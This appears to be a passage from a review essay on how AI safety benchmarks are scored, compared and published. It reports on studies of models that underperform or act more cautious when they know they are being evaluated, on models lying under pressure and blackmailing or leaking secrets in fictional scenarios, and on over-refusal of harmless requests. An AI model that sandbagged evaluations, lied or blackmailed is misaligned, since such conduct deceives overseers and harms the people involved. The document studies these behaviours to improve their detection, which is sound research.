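Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 8.5% of one set and 58.1% of another. Refusal rates on FalseReject are high by design, because Zhang and colleagues kept only requests that at least one of four models refused. The top and bottom of the ranking were again fairly stable. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused most often on every set, and Mistral 7B refused least often on four of the five. In the middle of the ranking, Llama 3.3 refused slightly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on XSTest but less than a quarter as often on PHTest.

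### Leading models and the format of the question

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on four benchmarks covering social bias, truthfulness, over-refusal and sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them). Each model answered directly and through three kinds of scaffold (software that calls a model several times and combines the results). Gringras registered the main design before collecting the data and analysed 60,112 responses.

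In a smaller experiment, five models answered the same questions in multiple-choice form and in open form, using their own words. On the safety benchmarks, the share of safe answers was about 5 to 20 percentage points higher in the open form. The gap was largest for sycophancy, where the format also changed which model ranked first. GPT-5.2 gave an independent answer 57% of the time in multiple-choice form, ahead of Opus 4.6 at 42%. In the open form, Opus 4.6 scored 75% and GPT-5.2 scored 60%. A program marked the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open ones, so the gap may come from the scoring as well as from the models' behaviour.

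Format also explains part of the apparent effect of scaffolds. One scaffold, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, has the model work on each separately and then combines the answers. It lowered the average safety score by 7.3 points, but the calls for the separate parts usually omitted the multiple-choice options. When Gringras put the options back on two of the benchmarks, four of five models recovered between 40% and 91% of their losses, while the fifth, Llama 4, recovered nothing.

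To find out whether an overall safety score is reliable, Gringras used generalizability theory, a method from educational testing. Examiners who set four essay questions want to know whether the students would rank the same way on four others. Here the models take the place of the students, and the benchmarks and scaffolds take the place of the essay questions and the conditions of the exam. In simplified form, the reliability of the average score is

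G = stable variance between models ÷ (stable variance between models + variance from the choice of tests)

A G of 1 would mean that the models' relative scores do not depend on which benchmarks and scaffolds the researchers used. Gringras estimated a G of 0.251, so about a quarter of the variation in the average scores reflected consistent differences between models. Most of the rest arose because models did well on some benchmarks and badly on others. If nearly all the remaining variance comes from the benchmarks, using 12 benchmarks instead of 4 divides it by three and raises G to 0.251 ÷ (0.251 + 0.749/3), or about 0.50. Gringras's full calculation, which also doubles the number of scaffolds, gives 0.51.

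The estimate is very uncertain. It is based on five models, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.879, which covers everything from useless to very good. Without the sycophancy benchmark, the estimate rises to 0.58. Before Gringras removed faulty records, it was 0.00, which is close to how Khan and Hadfield-Menell describe the study's result. G could also be low because bias and sycophancy are separate properties. Their average would then have no clear meaning, even if each benchmark measured its own property well. Gringras also built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the tested models, and asks for an independent replication.

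### When the judge is wrong

Judges can disagree because they define harm differently, but they also make mistakes by their own definitions. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 human-labelled responses, half of them harmful, in other styles. The human labels stayed almost unchanged, but HarmBench's judge missed 36% of the harmful responses when they read like stories, up from 12% for the originals. That is a difference of 12 responses out of 50, so the exact size is uncertain. WildGuard, the most accurate judge on the original responses at 93%, missed every harmful response when the researchers put harmless text before and after each one.

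In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 models as judges that choose the safer of two responses. In one experiment, the responses were identical except that one began with an apology. The right verdict was a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic version almost every time. In a more realistic experiment, the judges compared responses from two different models. Adding an apology to one model's responses changed its share of wins by at most 15 percentage points, and changing the order of the responses had a larger effect, up to 29 points. Khan and Hadfield-Menell quote the first experiment's figure of up to 98%, but the second experiment is a better guide to real comparisons. Judges that agreed more with people were not reliably harder to mislead, and a panel of judges reduced the problem without removing it.

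Jailbreaks make judging harder because they often produce garbled or evasive text. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports human labels for 6,642 HarmBench responses that StrongREJECT's fine-tuned judge had marked as harmful. People considered only 1,437 of them harmful. On a balanced selection from these responses, four other judges did little better than chance on average. The sample includes only responses that one judge had marked as harmful, so it leaves out the many plain refusals that any judge would recognise. The result therefore does not show that these judges are useless in general, but it does show that judges are weakest on the responses that determine how strong a jailbreak appears.

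An attack that makes many attempts benefits most from these mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, and an attack makes 1,000 independent attempts at each request, all of which fail. The chance of at least one false success per request is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, so the attack would still score about 63%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that Best-of-N, an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts, gained disproportionately from such errors.

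Researchers can correct for a judge's errors if they know how often it makes them. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected score is a mixture of harmful responses that the judge catches and harmless ones that it wrongly flags. Rearranging their equation gives

true rate = (score − f) ÷ (c − f)

where c is the share of harmful responses that the judge catches and f is the share of harmless ones that it flags. The correction removes the gap between their two equally safe systems, which had scored 60% and 46%. For the first system, c is 0.90 and f is 0.30, so the true rate is 0.30 ÷ 0.60, or 50%. For the second, c is 0.76 and f is 0.16, which also gives 50%. The correction works only if researchers estimate both error rates separately for each system, and for that they need human labels. It also cannot settle what people should label as harmful in the first place.

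### One procedure for many models

Developers had reported results on different and often narrow selections of safety tests, and several groups have tried to make results easier to compare. *HELM Safety*, by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, ran 24 models on five existing benchmarks under one procedure and published a leaderboard. A program marks the multiple-choice questions about social bias. All other scores are the average of marks from two judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B.

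Within the leaderboard, every model faces the same prompts and the same judges, so a difference between two models cannot come from a change of scorer. This addresses the problem in the ForbiddenQuestions example, but the judges still treat models differently because of their style. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found GPT-4o, among other judges, sensitive to apologies. Both of the leaderboard's judges are also among its 24 models, so each scored its own responses. Using two judges helps only where their errors differ.

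The choice of judges depended partly on which models would grade the responses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had the best overall safety score, often refused to grade harmful text. In one trial it graded only 73% of the responses.

The procedure also can't show whether different prompts would change the ranking. Kaiyom and colleagues retested nine models on HarmBench requests with jailbreaks added. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed first, but Claude 3 Haiku fell from second place to fourth and the smaller Llama 3 rose from sixth to third. They warn that the benchmarks do not cover every risk, that the top scores may be close to saturation, and that even the best models are likely to behave unsafely at times.

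### Shared code

Two groups can run the same benchmark and get different scores because they wrote different software for it. In one case from capability testing, Meta's LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 on the knowledge test MMLU with one program and 48.8 with another.

Gringras found that a scoring error had inflated the difference between two agent frameworks on a test of factual knowledge. The scoring program was supposed to find the letter of the model's chosen answer, but when a response began "I can determine that...", it recorded the pronoun as answer "I". Fixing the error reduced the gap between the frameworks from 48 points to 15. Statistical checks had not detected the problem, and Gringras found it only by reading the responses.

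Inspect Evals, an open collection of benchmark programs from the UK's AI Security Institute, is meant to reduce such differences. According to Allaire in *Announcing Inspect Evals*, organisations had been writing their own versions separately, duplicating work with little review. Researchers can now run dozens of benchmarks from the collection, each with a single command, and anyone can inspect or correct the code.

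If two groups use the same version of a program with the same settings, most accidental differences disappear. People may also find errors sooner, but until they do, everyone who uses the program gets the same wrong result. Shared code does not make different benchmarks agree, however. With perfect copies of both scorers, ForbiddenQuestions would still mark 97% of the responses as unsafe and JailbreakBench would still mark 12%.

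### A common record

Most existing results were not produced with a common procedure or common code. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) offers a standard file format for recording them and programs that convert results from Inspect, HELM and another popular tool. Each record has fields for who ran the test, which model they used and how they accessed it, the settings, and whether a high score is good or bad. A second file can hold every prompt and response. The public database has about 230,000 results, according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, and reproducing them could cost up to $370,000.

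Batzner and colleagues accept incomplete records because requiring complete ones would exclude most published results. This makes the gaps in current reporting visible. On average across 31 sources and formats, only 23% of records give the temperature, which controls how random a model's responses are, and only 27% name the service that ran the model. When two results conflict, as with LLaMA 65B, the database keeps both.

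Records of individual responses can also show why a result fails to repeat. Batzner and colleagues re-ran three models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared each answer with the official one. Most results agreed well. On one benchmark, the official and new runs used different questions. On another, one model's official responses were empty and scored zero, while its new ones contained text and scored slightly higher. Anyone who saw only the averages could have mistaken either problem for a real difference in ability.

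A common format cannot recover information that nobody recorded or convert one scorer's marks into another's. But if the records include the responses, a researcher can have a single judge score them all, as Khan and Hadfield-Menell did. If the prompts were similar, this comes closer than the other remedies to making old results comparable.

### What a paper has to report

Two safety scores are comparable only if readers can check that they came from the same measurement, or can work out what difference a change would make. Khan and Hadfield-Menell, Chouldechova and colleagues, Gringras, and Batzner and colleagues each recommend details to publish. Together with the experiments above, their advice suggests that a paper should report:

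- The exact prompts and their version, including any that the researchers left out, and how often the model answers them without an attack.
- The form of the questions, the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) and any scaffold. Changing from multiple choice to open answers was enough to change which model came first.
- The exact model version and the service or software that ran it. Gringras had to discard 2,000 responses labelled Gemini 3 Pro because they had come from Gemini 2.5 Pro.
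- The temperature, the maximum length of a response and any other settings that affect the output.
- The number of attempts at each request and the rule for counting a success. Chouldechova and colleagues got a score of 83% against a small Llama 2 model by sending plain requests 50 times each at a high temperature, with no jailbreak at all.
- The judge's model and version, its full instructions, any examples in them, the scale and the threshold for "unsafe".
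- The judge's error rates against human labels, separately for each model and each attack. Agreement should be corrected for chance, because two judges who each mark 90% of responses as safe at random will agree 82% of the time.
- The number of responses that the researchers excluded or could not score, and how they counted them.
- Separate results for each benchmark and category of harm, with the number of prompts and the margin of error, before any overall average.
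- The result under at least one other reasonable scorer, so that readers can see whether the conclusion depends on the choice.
- The individual responses and their marks, where it is safe to release them, so that other researchers can score them again.

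## Correlation studies: whether higher scores mean safer models

Even if every research group used the same prompts, judge and settings, their scores would be comparable but might still measure the wrong thing. For example, a quiz about moral dilemmas may mostly test reading comprehension. A company could then raise its safety score just by training a larger model.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) investigates how common it is to present a gain in general capability as a gain in safety, the practice its title refers to. It checks whether the models that do best on safety benchmarks are simply the most capable ones.

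### One capability score from twelve benchmarks

The main analysis covers 26 chat models and 12 capability benchmarks, on subjects such as school maths, medical exams and common sense. Ren and colleagues put the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then rescaled each column to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 so that benchmarks with widely spread scores would not dominate.

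They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the columns on which the models differ most. Benchmarks that rise and fall with the others get larger weights. A model's capability score is

capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

where each z is the model's rescaled score on one benchmark and each w is that benchmark's weight. This single number captured 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' results. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, while a very small Qwen model scored −7.56.

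Finally, the team oriented each safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model, then calculated the benchmark's Spearman correlation with the capability score. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

An invented example with five models and two capability tests shows the calculation. Because there are only two tests and their scores rise together, each test has a weight of 1/√2, or about 0.71.

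| Model | Maths | Knowledge | Capability score | Ethics quiz | Jailbreak resistance | Lack of weapons knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 45 | −1.65 | 52 | 60 | 70 |
| B | 30 | 40 | −1.36 | 60 | 35 | 72 |
| C | 40 | 60 | 0.00 | 58 | 75 | 61 |
| D | 50 | 70 | 0.93 | 71 | 40 | 50 |
| E | 60 | 85 | 2.08 | 80 | 55 | 38 |

Model A's maths score is 1.41 standard deviations below average and its knowledge score is 0.91 below, so its capability score is 0.71 × (−1.41 − 0.91) = −1.65. For five models without ties, the Spearman correlation is 1 − S/20, where S is the sum of the squared differences in rank. The ethics quiz ranks the models in the same order as capability except that B and C swap places, so its correlation with capability is 1 − 2/20 = 0.90. The correlation is 1 − 22/20 = −0.10 for jailbreak resistance and 1 − 38/20 = −0.90 for lack of weapons knowledge. A developer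 who trained a larger model could expect a better score on the quiz, no particular change in jailbreak resistance and a worse safety score on weapons knowledge.

### High, low and negative correlations

For comparison, Ren and colleagues note that maths scores on the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests, correlate at about 0.82. Their capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. They called correlations below 0.40 low.

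| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives responses that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids stereotypes | 0.29 |
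| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | Resists the jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful choices in text adventures | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for bioweapons | −0.88 |

Around half of the benchmarks they examined had high correlations. QuALITY is on the list because researchers use it to study how people could supervise models that know more than they do, but its score measures only reading comprehension.

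A benchmark's subject did not reliably predict its correlation. ANLI and jailbreak tests both count as robustness tests, but ANLI, a set of language puzzles that people wrote to fool older models, had a correlation of 0.82, while jailbreak tests had slightly negative correlations. BBQ, a test of social bias, had a correlation of −0.37 on ambiguous questions and 0.77 on questions where the passage supplies the answer. BBQ's designers included the second kind only for comparison, but Google DeepMind reported results on those questions as a safety metric.

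Even the scoring formula can make the difference. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, penalises the squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcome. If a model always states confidence c and is right a share p of the time, a simple version of the penalty is

(p − c)² + p(1 − p)

The Brier score is a penalty with two terms, the calibration error and a term that depends only on accuracy. A model that is right 60% of the time and states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its penalty is 0.24. A model that is right 95% of the time and states 85% confidence is less well calibrated, yet its penalty is only about 0.06. Across chat models, Brier results had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

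### Should safety be separable from capability?

Ren and colleagues propose defining AI safety research as work on goals empirically separable from general capability. They want designers to report each new benchmark's correlation with capability and to aim for a low correlation. They also want developers to stop citing highly correlated benchmarks as evidence of safety progress. They argue that companies will make models more capable anyway, so safety researchers should work on the problems that greater capability will not solve.

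The proposal is more convincing as advice on where to spend research money than as a definition of safety. A medical chatbot that knows more about drug interactions is less likely to recommend a fatal combination, so a hospital should look at its score on a drug-interaction benchmark even though that score would probably track capability closely. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a post about the paper, partly allows for this by exempting from the analysis "diagnostic" benchmarks, which show whether a model has reached some threshold.

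A high correlation also does not guarantee that scaling will solve the problem. As the post acknowledges, the benchmark may miss cases where capability improves but safety does not.

A low correlation with capabilities doesn't make a benchmark good, since random scores would also have a low correlation. A strongly negative correlation is even harder to interpret, because the score still depends on capabilities. WMDP, for example, tests knowledge and reverses the score, so a model that knows no biology looks very safe. But WMDP is hard to use for safetywashing, because a larger model will usually score worse unless its developers address its dangerous knowledge.

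Some of the same researchers later built a benchmark to meet their own standard. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates honesty from accuracy by comparing a model's statements under pressure with its answers to neutral questions. It first gives the model a reason to say something false, for example by asking for a misleading press statement. It then establishes what the model believes by asking about the same fact three times without pressure. A model counts as lying if it contradicts its own belief and as honest if it sincerely repeats a mistake.

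Among 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to score higher on accuracy (a correlation of 0.87) but lower on honesty (−0.60). The scoring method may explain part of the negative correlation, because a model with no consistent belief cannot be counted as lying, and weaker models may have fewer consistent beliefs. Even so, Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 27%, a difference that an ordinary test of factual knowledge would not reveal.

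### What a particular method adds

A correlation across models is weak evidence about any one safety method. Suppose that, in the invented example, a team trains model C with a new method. Its ethics score rises from 58 to 75, above that of the more capable model D, while its maths and knowledge scores stay the same. Capability cannot explain this gain, even though it had a correlation of 0.90 with ethics scores among the original models. Research on defences usually makes this kind of comparison, in which everyone starts from the same model.

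Ren and colleagues reply that researchers tend to stop holding the model constant once a benchmark becomes popular. Early researchers on blurred and noisy images used metrics that controlled for a model's general accuracy, but later papers gradually stopped using them. Ren and colleagues would therefore build the control into the benchmark. That makes sense for a leaderboard that compares finished models, but a paper that tests one method on one model need only report capability before and after.

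In the comments on the team's post, a reader called shash42 objected that the correlations reflect the history of model releases more than the benchmarks. Newer models are more capable, and their developers probably also had better safety methods, so capability and safety would rise together even if neither caused the other. shash42 also predicted that WMDP's negative correlation would turn positive if developers began removing dangerous knowledge from their best models. Someone could also lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing which models to include.

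adamk, one of the paper's authors, agreed that the correlations are not causal and may not last, and defended them as a starting point for finding problems that persist with scale. Some have already changed. On TruthfulQA, larger models at first did worse because they repeated more misconceptions, and later ones did better. The post also describes the ideal safety technique as one that ties safety to capability, so that every stronger model is also safer. A method that succeeded in this way would raise the benchmark's correlation and make it look more like a tool for safetywashing.

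Another commenter, nostalgebraist, pointed out that a correlation doesn't measure the size of an improvement. If greater capability raises a safety score only from 50% to 51%, the models could still rank in the same order on capability and safety, but no company would advertise the gain. adamk accepted the point. Benchmark designers who report a correlation with capability should therefore also report how much the safety scores differ between models.

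### Re-tests on newer models

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. They dropped eight benchmarks whose rankings were unreliable. To see whether the results depended on older models, they repeated the analysis separately for the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released later. Eight of the nine main results held in both groups, and the ninth had the same sign but was less certain.

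Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability than with other kinds of safety benchmark. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was negative. This supports *Safetywashing*, but the correlations differed in strength by only 0.04 on average, or 0.06 among the newer models. Desai and colleagues also found that BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. This score is often the only bias result that companies report with a new model.

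Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model, illustrates shash42's prediction. It refused 666 of 1,000 WMDP questions, and the researchers counted each refusal as a wrong answer. On a reversed scale, a capable model that refuses to answer therefore looks safe, although it may well be able to answer correctly.

Jailbreak resistance is still only weakly related to capability. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), an analysis of a large public contest to attack AI agents, found some tendency for more capable models to be harder to attack, but no consistent pattern. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but very different attack success rates. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies says that capability benchmarks account for only about a tenth of the variation in jailbreak resistance. The time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months,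 which Davies attributes to engineering work on safeguards.

For AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions, the correlation between safety and capability scores also depends on the metric. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han et al., 2026) examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of an agent's actions and labels them safe or unsafe. The benchmark's headline score had a correlation of 0.76 with the knowledge test MMLU, while the share of safe records that a model labelled correctly had a correlation of only 0.16. The headline score also has a flaw unrelated to capability, since a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten 5 of the 21 models.

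The same study shows that correlations from small samples can be misleading. Across seven models, scores on R-Judge and AgentHarm, a test of harmful agent tasks, had a correlation of −0.64, which suggested a trade-off. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. *Safetywashing* used 26 chat models, which is still a small sample. If the models were independent, a measured correlation of 0.30 would be compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to 0.6, and one of 0.80 with about 0.6 to 0.9. The high correlations are therefore fairly secure, but the true values of some of the low ones could be above the 0.40 line. Models from the same company resemble one another, so the true uncertainty is greater.

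### Item response theory

Correlating total scores treats every question on a benchmark alike. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, estimates the properties of each question and each test-taker together. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied it to 192 language models and eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 questions. Two of the four researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute, which published the study in August 2026. The basic formula is

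P(pass) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's "ability", b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates models above and below that difficulty. On a harmful request, a pass usually means a refusal, so a model with high ability is stricter, not cleverer.

If a question has difficulty 0 and discrimination 2, a model with ability 1 passes it 88% of the time and one with ability −1 passes it 12% of the time. If the discrimination is 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%, so a researcher learns much less from a single response.

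The team fitted this formula to each benchmark separately, which gave every model eight ability scores. For the 134 models with complete data, they looked for a smaller number of underlying factors that could explain how the eight scores vary together. One factor explained 47% of the variance and two explained 69%. They settled on three, which explained 77%.

| Factor | Benchmark | Judge |
|---|---|---|
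| Refusal strictness | HarmBench | Language model |
| Refusal strictness | SORRY-Bench | Fine-tuned language model |
| Refusal strictness | Adversarial Humanities Benchmark | Language model |
| Refusal strictness, reversed | OR-Bench-Hard | Language model |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | Similarity to reference answers |
| Truthfulness | Do-Not-Answer | Classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench | Search for phrases |
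| Contextual harm | Health-ORSC | Search for phrases |

Models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89, so running both adds little. OR-Bench-Hard tests for over-refusal, so a model passes by answering a harmless request. Its correlations with the other two benchmarks ranged from −0.67 to −0.77, so models that were good at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse harmless ones. Desai and colleagues also found a negative correlation between scores on refusal and over-refusal benchmarks, averaging −0.42.

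Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness. Contextual harm correlated with refusal strictness at 0.65 and is the least certain of the three factors. Some statistical criteria favoured two factors over three, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues consider it firmly established only that there are at least two.

The third factor is also doubtful because it may partly reflect how AdvBench and Health-ORSC are scored. They are the only two of the eight benchmarks scored by a phrase search, and AdvBench, a plain list of harmful requests, has no obvious link to context. Desai and colleagues found a similar effect on a larger scale. Whether two benchmarks both used a language model as judge was a better predictor of how similarly they ranked models than whether they covered the same subject.

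Models that score higher on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tend to score lower on OR-Bench-Hard, so averaging the three partly cancels out the differences between models. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores makes the three benchmarks agree much more closely, but the average then measures strictness, and a model that refused everything would rank first. Reporting separate scores for refusal and over-refusal avoids both problems.

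### Ten questions instead of a thousand

Item response theory can also make testing cheaper. The information that a question gives about a model is

information = a² × P(pass) × (1 − P(pass))

A question with discrimination 2 has an information value of 1 when the model has an even chance of passing. If the model's ability is three units above the question's difficulty, the value falls to about 0.01, because the model will almost certainly pass. An adaptive test therefore starts with a rough estimate of the model's ability, gives the model the most informative question at that level, updates the estimate and repeats.

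To test this, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted the formula on three-quarters of the models and tried short tests on the rest. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, estimates of the full scores from about ten adaptive questions had 18% to 34% less error than estimates from ten random ones. The resulting rankings correlated at 0.92 to 0.94 with the full rankings, at 1% to 3% of the cost. The advantage fades as tests get longer. With 50 questions, random selection estimated scores as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

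Ten questions are enough to place a model among a very varied group, from tiny open models to leading commercial ones, but detecting a one-point difference between two defences takes thousands of prompts. Someone must first run the full benchmark on many models, and the best questions for today's models may be too easy for later ones. The short test is most useful for repeated checks, for example after each round of training.

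### Models that hide their usual behaviour

A model that behaves differently during a test can get a misleading score. This is called sandbagging when the model underperforms on purpose. Item response theory can help look for such behavior without access to the model's internals. If a model refuses requests that most models answer but answers some that nearly all models refuse, its pattern of responses is improbable even if its total score looks normal. Examiners use the same idea, called person-fit, to catch people who cheat or answer carelessly.

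To imitate a model that makes itself look safer than usual, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. They set the threshold so that 10% of ordinary models would trigger a false alarm. Person-fit caught 90% of cases where the extra caution applied only to the model's weakest category of harm, and 97% where it applied only when a certain phrase appeared. It caught 35% of cases where the model was more cautious throughout, because such a model resembles one that is naturally strict. Comparing the model with its own earlier results caught 84% of those cases, and the two checks together caught 94% to 97% of each of the three kinds.

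These rates could inspire too much confidence. If 5 models in 100 were sandbagging in one category, person-fit would flag about 14 models, and 9 or 10 of those would not be sandbagging. The artificial cases also followed a simple instruction. A model that had learned to evade such checks could vary its responses more carefully, and the team did not test one.

The researchers also used response patterns to check which model a commercial service was running. They correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models from each model's responses to 500 questions. This method could help prevent the kind of mislabelling that Gringras found.

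### How many things safety benchmarks measure

*Safetywashing* and the item response study are fairly consistent, although neither answers the whole question. Ren and colleagues found that TruthfulQA scores mostly follow capability and that jailbreak resistance does not. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included no capability tests, but they found that TruthfulQA and the refusal benchmarks belong to nearly unrelated factors. Plausibly, their truthfulness factor is largely general capability, and the refusal factor reflects how cautious developers choose to make a model. If so, eight benchmarks may measure only two clearly different things, plus a third that could partly be an effect of scoring.

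The number of dimensions is probably higher for safety benchmarks as a whole, because the eight do not cover bias, privacy or honesty under pressure. In the broader collection that Desai and colleagues tested, two benchmarks with the same safety label often ranked models quite differently. The average correlation between benchmarks with the same label was 0.29 lower for safety than for capability. Some of these benchmarks may be poor, or a word like "bias" may cover several properties. Either way, safety has too many dimensions for one score, but probably far fewer than there are benchmarks.

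Correlations between benchmarks cannot show which of these dimensions predict harm. Wang and colleagues compared agent benchmarks with behaviour on other tests, after adjusting for general knowledge. AgentHarm had a correlation of 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks on a separate set of requests, but both tests measure compliance with harmful requests. None of the three benchmarks with enough data clearly predicted whether a model would blackmail someone or leak secrets in fictional scenarios, though the sample was too small to rule out a moderate relationship. Mistral Large blackmailed someone or leaked secrets in 85% of decisions, and o3-mini did so in 1%. Models with similar knowledge scores differed considerably depending on which company had made them, so a developer's choices seem to matter a great deal. None of these studies compared benchmark scores with harm to actual users.

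## Publication records: where benchmark papers appear and which are cited

A benchmark can help its designers' careers whether or not its scores predict harm. Advocates who say that benchmarks make safety work easier to publish could mean that papers introducing benchmarks are easy to publish, or that new methods are easier to publish because an existing benchmark provides a baseline to beat. There is a fair amount of evidence about the first effect and very little about the second.

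### A track for benchmark papers

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at annual conferences. Papers about datasets and benchmarks used to fit badly there because most conference papers presented algorithms. In 2021, one of these conferences, NeurIPS, opened a separate Datasets and Benchmarks track. The track had its own proceedings that year, but its papers now appear in the main NeurIPS proceedings.

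The NeurIPS Datasets and Benchmarks track received 987 submissions in 2023, 1,820 in 2024 and 1,995 in 2025, according to *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025). In 2024 it accepted 25.3% of submissions, compared with 25.8% in the main track. The track gives benchmark papers a dedicated venue, but not one that is obviously easier to get into. These totals cover all of machine learning, so they don't show how many of the papers were about safety.

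The chairs found benchmark papers hard to rank. Datasets seldom have the kind of technical error that a paper about an algorithm may contain, and reviewers can reasonably disagree about whether a dataset for a small field is worth as much as one for a popular problem. Scores were higher and closer together than in the main track. For any paper below the average score of 4.25, the chairs asked the people overseeing the reviews to describe its merits in writing. A benchmark may help reviewers assess a new defence faster, but they have no similar aid for assessing the benchmark itself.

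Since 2025, the track has required authors to host new datasets in lasting public repositories and describe them in a standard machine-readable format. The 2026 NeurIPS call for papers also requires working code for any benchmark suite. Reviewers must be able to get the data and code without asking the authors, or the organisers can reject the paper without review. The data and code must be public by the deadline for the final version.

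These rules make it possible to check a benchmark, but reviewers don't always check. In a survey after the 2025 round, 77% of the reviewers who replied said the datasets were easy to access, but 11% had judged the paper alone without looking directly at the data. Only 155 of the track's 2,680 reviewers replied, and more conscientious reviewers may have been more likely to reply.

### The SafeBench prizes

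In March 2024 the Center for AI Safety opened SafeBench, a competition funded by Schmidt Sciences that offered $250,000 in prizes for new safety benchmarks. Entrants could submit a paper published after the launch or a write-up with source code. According to the center's *$250K in Prizes*, entrants had to make their code and data public by default, with possible exceptions for datasets about dangerous capabilities.

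The competition drew nearly 100 entries. Judges considered how clearly each benchmark assessed safety, how beneficial progress on it would be and how easy it was to score. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* announced eight winners in 2025.

| Winner | Prize | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | $50,000 | Solving 40 professional-level hacking exercises |
| AgentDojo | $50,000 | Resisting prompt injection while using tools |
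| BackdoorLLM | $50,000 | Attacks that plant hidden triggers in a model |
| CVE-Bench | $20,000 | Exploiting 40 critical flaws in web applications |
| JailBreakV | $20,000 | Resisting jailbreaks in models that accept images |
| Poser | $20,000 | Detecting models that fake good behaviour, from their internals |
| Situational Awareness Dataset | $20,000 | A model's knowledge of itself and its situation |
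| BioLP-bench | $20,000 | Correcting errors in biology lab protocols |

Half of the winners (Cybench, CVE-Bench, the Situational Awareness Dataset and BioLP-bench) measure what a model can do. They can help a developer judge how dangerous a model might be, but they do not directly compare safety methods. AgentDojo and Poser are closer to what advocates of a common baseline want, because a researcher can use them to test a new defence or a new way of detecting deception.

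Two of the winners clearly found users. By the time of the announcement, the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes and Anthropic had used Cybench to evaluate leading models. AgentDojo became the standard prompt-injection test on which Nasr and colleagues tried some of their adaptive attacks.

The prizes probably contributed little to either success. Invariant Labs, which developed AgentDojo with ETH Zurich, presented it at NeurIPS 2024, before the competition closed. Cybench already had official users when it won its prize. The prize money may have encouraged other entrants to build benchmarks, but the list of winners doesn't show how many would have built them anyway.

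### Where 195 safety benchmarks appeared

Solanke's catalogue, published in April 2026, goes back to 2018 and records where each benchmark appeared, what it measures and whether anyone maintains it. Only 7 benchmarks are in the "Popular" tier, which is for those that are clearly community standards or have many citations.

Solanke reports that 36% of the benchmarks appear only as preprints on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers without peer review. The catalogue lists 46 such benchmarks, which is 24% of 195, so the 36% seems to refer to the roughly 128 whose venue is known. On that reading, about 82 of the 128 appeared in a conference or journal. If every benchmark with an unknown venue were also a preprint, the share would be 58%. Either way, many safety benchmarks pass peer review, though a catalogue is likely to miss benchmarks that nobody noticed.

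The most common peer-reviewed venues were, in order, ACL, EMNLP, ICLR, NAACL, NeurIPS and ICML. Three of the first four are language-processing conferences, so the special track at NeurIPS is not the main route for safety benchmarks. Researchers might have published many of them without it.

Benchmark releases rose by 307% in 2023 to a peak of 57, which implies about 14 in 2022. They fell by 18% in 2024 and more steeply in 2025. Solanke links the rise to the release of GPT-4 and interprets the fall as a sign that researchers are starting to consolidate existing work. The catalogue may instead be missing recent benchmarks. Submissions to the NeurIPS track nearly doubled in 2024, while Solanke's count fell.

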